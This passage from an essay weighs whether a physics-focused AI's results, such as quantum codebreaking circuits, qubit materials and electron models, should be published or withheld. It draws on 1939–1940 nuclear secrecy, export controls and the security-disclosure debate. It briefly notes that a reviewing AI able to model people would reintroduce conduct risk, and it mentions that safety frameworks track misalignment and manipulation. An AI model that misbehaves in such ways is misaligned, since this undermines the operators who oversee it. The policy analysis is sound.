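Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the agreement. It had already published the news that fission releases neutrons, and in April it published an estimate of how many. The French physicists believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. They needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and they expected private papers to reach Germany anyway. An American news report had also led them to believe, wrongly, that a group in Washington had beaten them to the discovery. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in an American journal that had been submitted before everyone had joined the agreement.

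The French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission was too high, since the correct figure is about 2.5. But it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

A year later, with Europe at war, American physicists were more successful at keeping results secret. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down without losing too many. George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked Fermi not to publish. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. By then the American physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded journal editors to send him papers on uranium, and a committee of physicists decided which ones to withhold. Smyth stresses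 that the arrangement was purely voluntary.

The committee came too late to stop a June 1940 paper in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reported making neptunium from uranium. This was a step towards plutonium, which later fuelled one of the first atomic bombs. According to Weart, McMillan and Abelson saw no connection between their work and fission. An AI that publishes thousands of results would create many more chances for this kind of mistake.

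The carbon secret was easier to keep than the secret of Google's circuits. Only a difficult experiment could reveal it, and the Germans who did the experiment made an error that nobody corrected. A researcher who designs a circuit for point addition can test it on an ordinary computer within seconds. The war had also cut off most contact between the two sides, whereas Schrottenloher could read Google's papers as soon as they appeared.

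### Controlling topics, answers and recipients

The operator of a physics-only AI could control which topics it learns, which answers it releases and who receives them. The table applies each control to three results the AI might produce.

| Result | Control the topics | Control the answers | Control the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| General multiplication circuit | Would rule out most work on quantum algorithms | Reviewers may see nothing dangerous in it | Hard, because anyone can copy and use it |
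| Better qubit material | Possible, but related research may lead to it | Fairly effective if reviewers recognise it | Fairly effective, because few laboratories can make good qubits |
| More accurate model of electrons in solids | Would rule out much of materials science | Hard, because the danger lies in later uses | Possible if the operator keeps the model and sells only its answers |

Google's experience suggests that the multiplication circuit is the hardest to control. Even if the operator forbade any mention of cryptography, the AI could still produce the circuit in response to a request about optimisation. Removing Shor's algorithm from the training data wouldn't help much either, because the people who want to use it already know how it works.

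A better qubit material would be easier to keep secret. The operator could forbid research on quantum hardware, though some results would slip through. Superconducting qubits lose their quantum states partly because of defects in thin insulating layers, and transistors have similar defects. An AI trying to improve transistors might therefore find a cleaner insulator that also made better qubits. But if a reviewer noticed this in time, withholding the recipe could delay rivals by years, because they would have to grow and measure many samples to find it themselves, much as the Germans had to measure carbon.

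The operator of the electron model could keep the software on its own computers and answer requests only from approved customers. A customer who asks about electrons in a metal oxide might be working on batteries, transistors or qubits, and the physics is much the same in each case. Because the operator could tell little about the purpose from the question, it would have to base approval mostly on what it knows about the customer.

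A physics-only AI could not make these decisions itself. A reviewer has to know who might want a result, what they would do with it and what equipment they have. The AI's designers deliberately left out most of that knowledge. The operator would need either human reviewers, who might not keep up with a fast system, or a second AI that models people. The second AI would bring back some of the conduct risk the operator had hoped to avoid.

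### What existing law covers

Governments already restrict who can receive some of this technology. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most American export controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024) announced new restrictions that partner countries had broadly agreed to. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), created worldwide licence requirements, so exporters may need permission even for sales to friendly countries. It also expanded the controls on chip-making equipment, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*.

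The controls on quantum computers depend on both the number of qubits and their error rate. The lowest threshold in Base's *ECCN 4A906* is 34 working, connected qubits with an error rate of no more than one in 10,000 for a standard two-qubit gate. According to Berkeley Lab, the rule also covers materials, software and technology for developing quantum computers, so instructions for making a better qubit could need a licence before anyone has built a computer that uses it.

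Sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague inside the United States can count as an export too. Ivezic emphasises that officials presume against granting licences for people from certain countries. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced technologies* explains that the rule exempts some sharing to protect ongoing research and allows more under a general licence that requires annual reports. The reporting requirement was still in force in June 2026, according to eCFR's *Reporting on quantum deemed exports and deemed reexports*. Kate Timmerman, who heads the Chicago Quantum Exchange, told the American Institute of Physics that officials had designed the controls not to inhibit research.

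American export rules also generally exempt published information and the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. An operator might therefore need a licence to send a qubit recipe privately to a foreign company, but not to post it publicly online. The exemption protects open science, but it makes publishing legally simpler than private sharing, even though publishing is riskier.

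The United States can also keep patent applications secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office withholds an application if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Szilard used a similar British power in the 1930s when he asked for his patent on chain reactions to be kept secret. The American law mainly covers inventions that someone tries to patent, so it would have little effect on a team that simply posts its circuits.

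Officials could also cut off access to the AI itself. According to Ivezic, in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models for all customers, and the order took effect within hours. Cutting off access would be a crude way to stop a few dangerous results, since it would also block all the harmless ones.

AI companies' own safety frameworks are unlikely to fill these gaps. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's covered similar areas, plus manipulation and misalignment. Neither had a category for quantum codebreaking or chip physics. A developer might treat a codebreaking circuit as a cybersecurity risk, but the cybersecurity categories mostly concerned AI that breaks into existing computers. A better transistor would be even harder to classify, although it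 would help every AI developer who could buy chips made with it.

### The case for publishing

Security researchers have argued about disclosure for decades, and many favour openness. When Aaronson compared Google's result to early nuclear research, the cryptographers he most respected told him that experience in their field had settled the question in favour of publishing. They said that if publishing frightened people who still relied on vulnerable systems, perhaps those people needed to be frightened.

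Google's team agreed that defenders need to know what resources an attack would require, so the dispute is about whether to publish the circuits. Publishing them lets anyone check the estimates. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) argues that security teams could use the estimates with more confidence once Schrottenloher had released working code. Trail of Bits says defenders benefit from technical details. The company recommends releasing them about 30 days after a fix becomes available, and says a zero-knowledge proof does not replace eventual release.

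Cain and colleagues published their estimates for neutral-atom machines in full at almost the same time as Google announced its result. According to Ivezic, Oratomic, the company behind much of the neutral-atom work, argued that withholding such results would slow the whole field and that publishing credible figures would replace speculation. Ivezic warns that if companies stop publishing, fraudsters will be able to claim that secrecy rules prevent them from proving their discoveries. He would ask anyone who makes that claim for a demonstration, such as factoring a public challenge number, which would prove the ability without revealing the method.

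Nobody can use an attack circuit until a large enough quantum computer exists. Keeping the circuit secret would protect people only if the secret lasted until then and attackers couldn't find a good design themselves. Google's circuit stayed secret for two months, while the company's migration to post-quantum cryptography will take until 2029 if it meets its target.

The estimate of half a million qubits may have helped attackers more than the circuits would have, because it could persuade a government that building the machine was worth the money. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Britain, calculated how much of the rare uranium-235 a bomb would need. The amount was small enough to make a bomb seem practical, and they kept the result secret. Aaronson had this example in mind when he asked whether quantum computing would soon reach a point where researchers should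 stop publishing. If the comparison holds, Google withheld the less important part of its result. But the estimate is also what defenders most need, so withholding it would have hurt them too.

### Chips have no equivalent of new cryptography

People who learn of a better quantum attack can protect themselves by changing their cryptography, but a company or government that learns of a better transistor has no comparable way to protect itself from faster AI. It could fund more safety research or tighten its rules, but nobody knows how much of either would be enough. Keeping a quantum attack secret could give the world time to replace its cryptography, which is a task that can be completed. Delaying better chips would help only if people used the time well.

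Advance warning could still be useful. Some rules for AI apply above a certain amount of computation, and governments could revise them sooner if they knew computation was about to become much cheaper. They would need only the performance figures and a likely date. An independent laboratory could check the figures by measuring samples, without learning how the inventor had made them, although a zero-knowledge proof couldn't verify a transistor. This would probably work for some inventions, since IBM's competitors could examine its disk heads without discovering that exposure to oxygen had improved them.

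Keeping the recipe from the public would do little to slow AI, however. An attacker needs to know the circuit to attack elliptic curves, but an AI developer can buy faster chips without knowing how they are made. Chipmakers already keep many of their methods secret and sell the products to anyone who can legally buy them. To prevent faster AI, the operator would have to withhold the discovery from chipmakers too, and so give up its benefits.

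Publishing the recipe would mainly change who benefits. A company or country that kept it secret might gain a large lead in AI, whereas if everyone had it, more chipmakers would adopt it and hardware would improve faster overall. People who fear concentrated power more than faster AI therefore have reason to prefer publication, while those with the opposite priority have reason to prefer secrecy.

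Controlling who receives a technology works better for chips than for circuits, because officials can count chips and refuse to license their export. In April 2026, for example, BIS (2026) gave chip designers until the end of the year to apply for approved status under its rules on advanced chips. But export controls determine only which countries and companies get the better chips, and the approved buyers include the American companies building the most capable AI.
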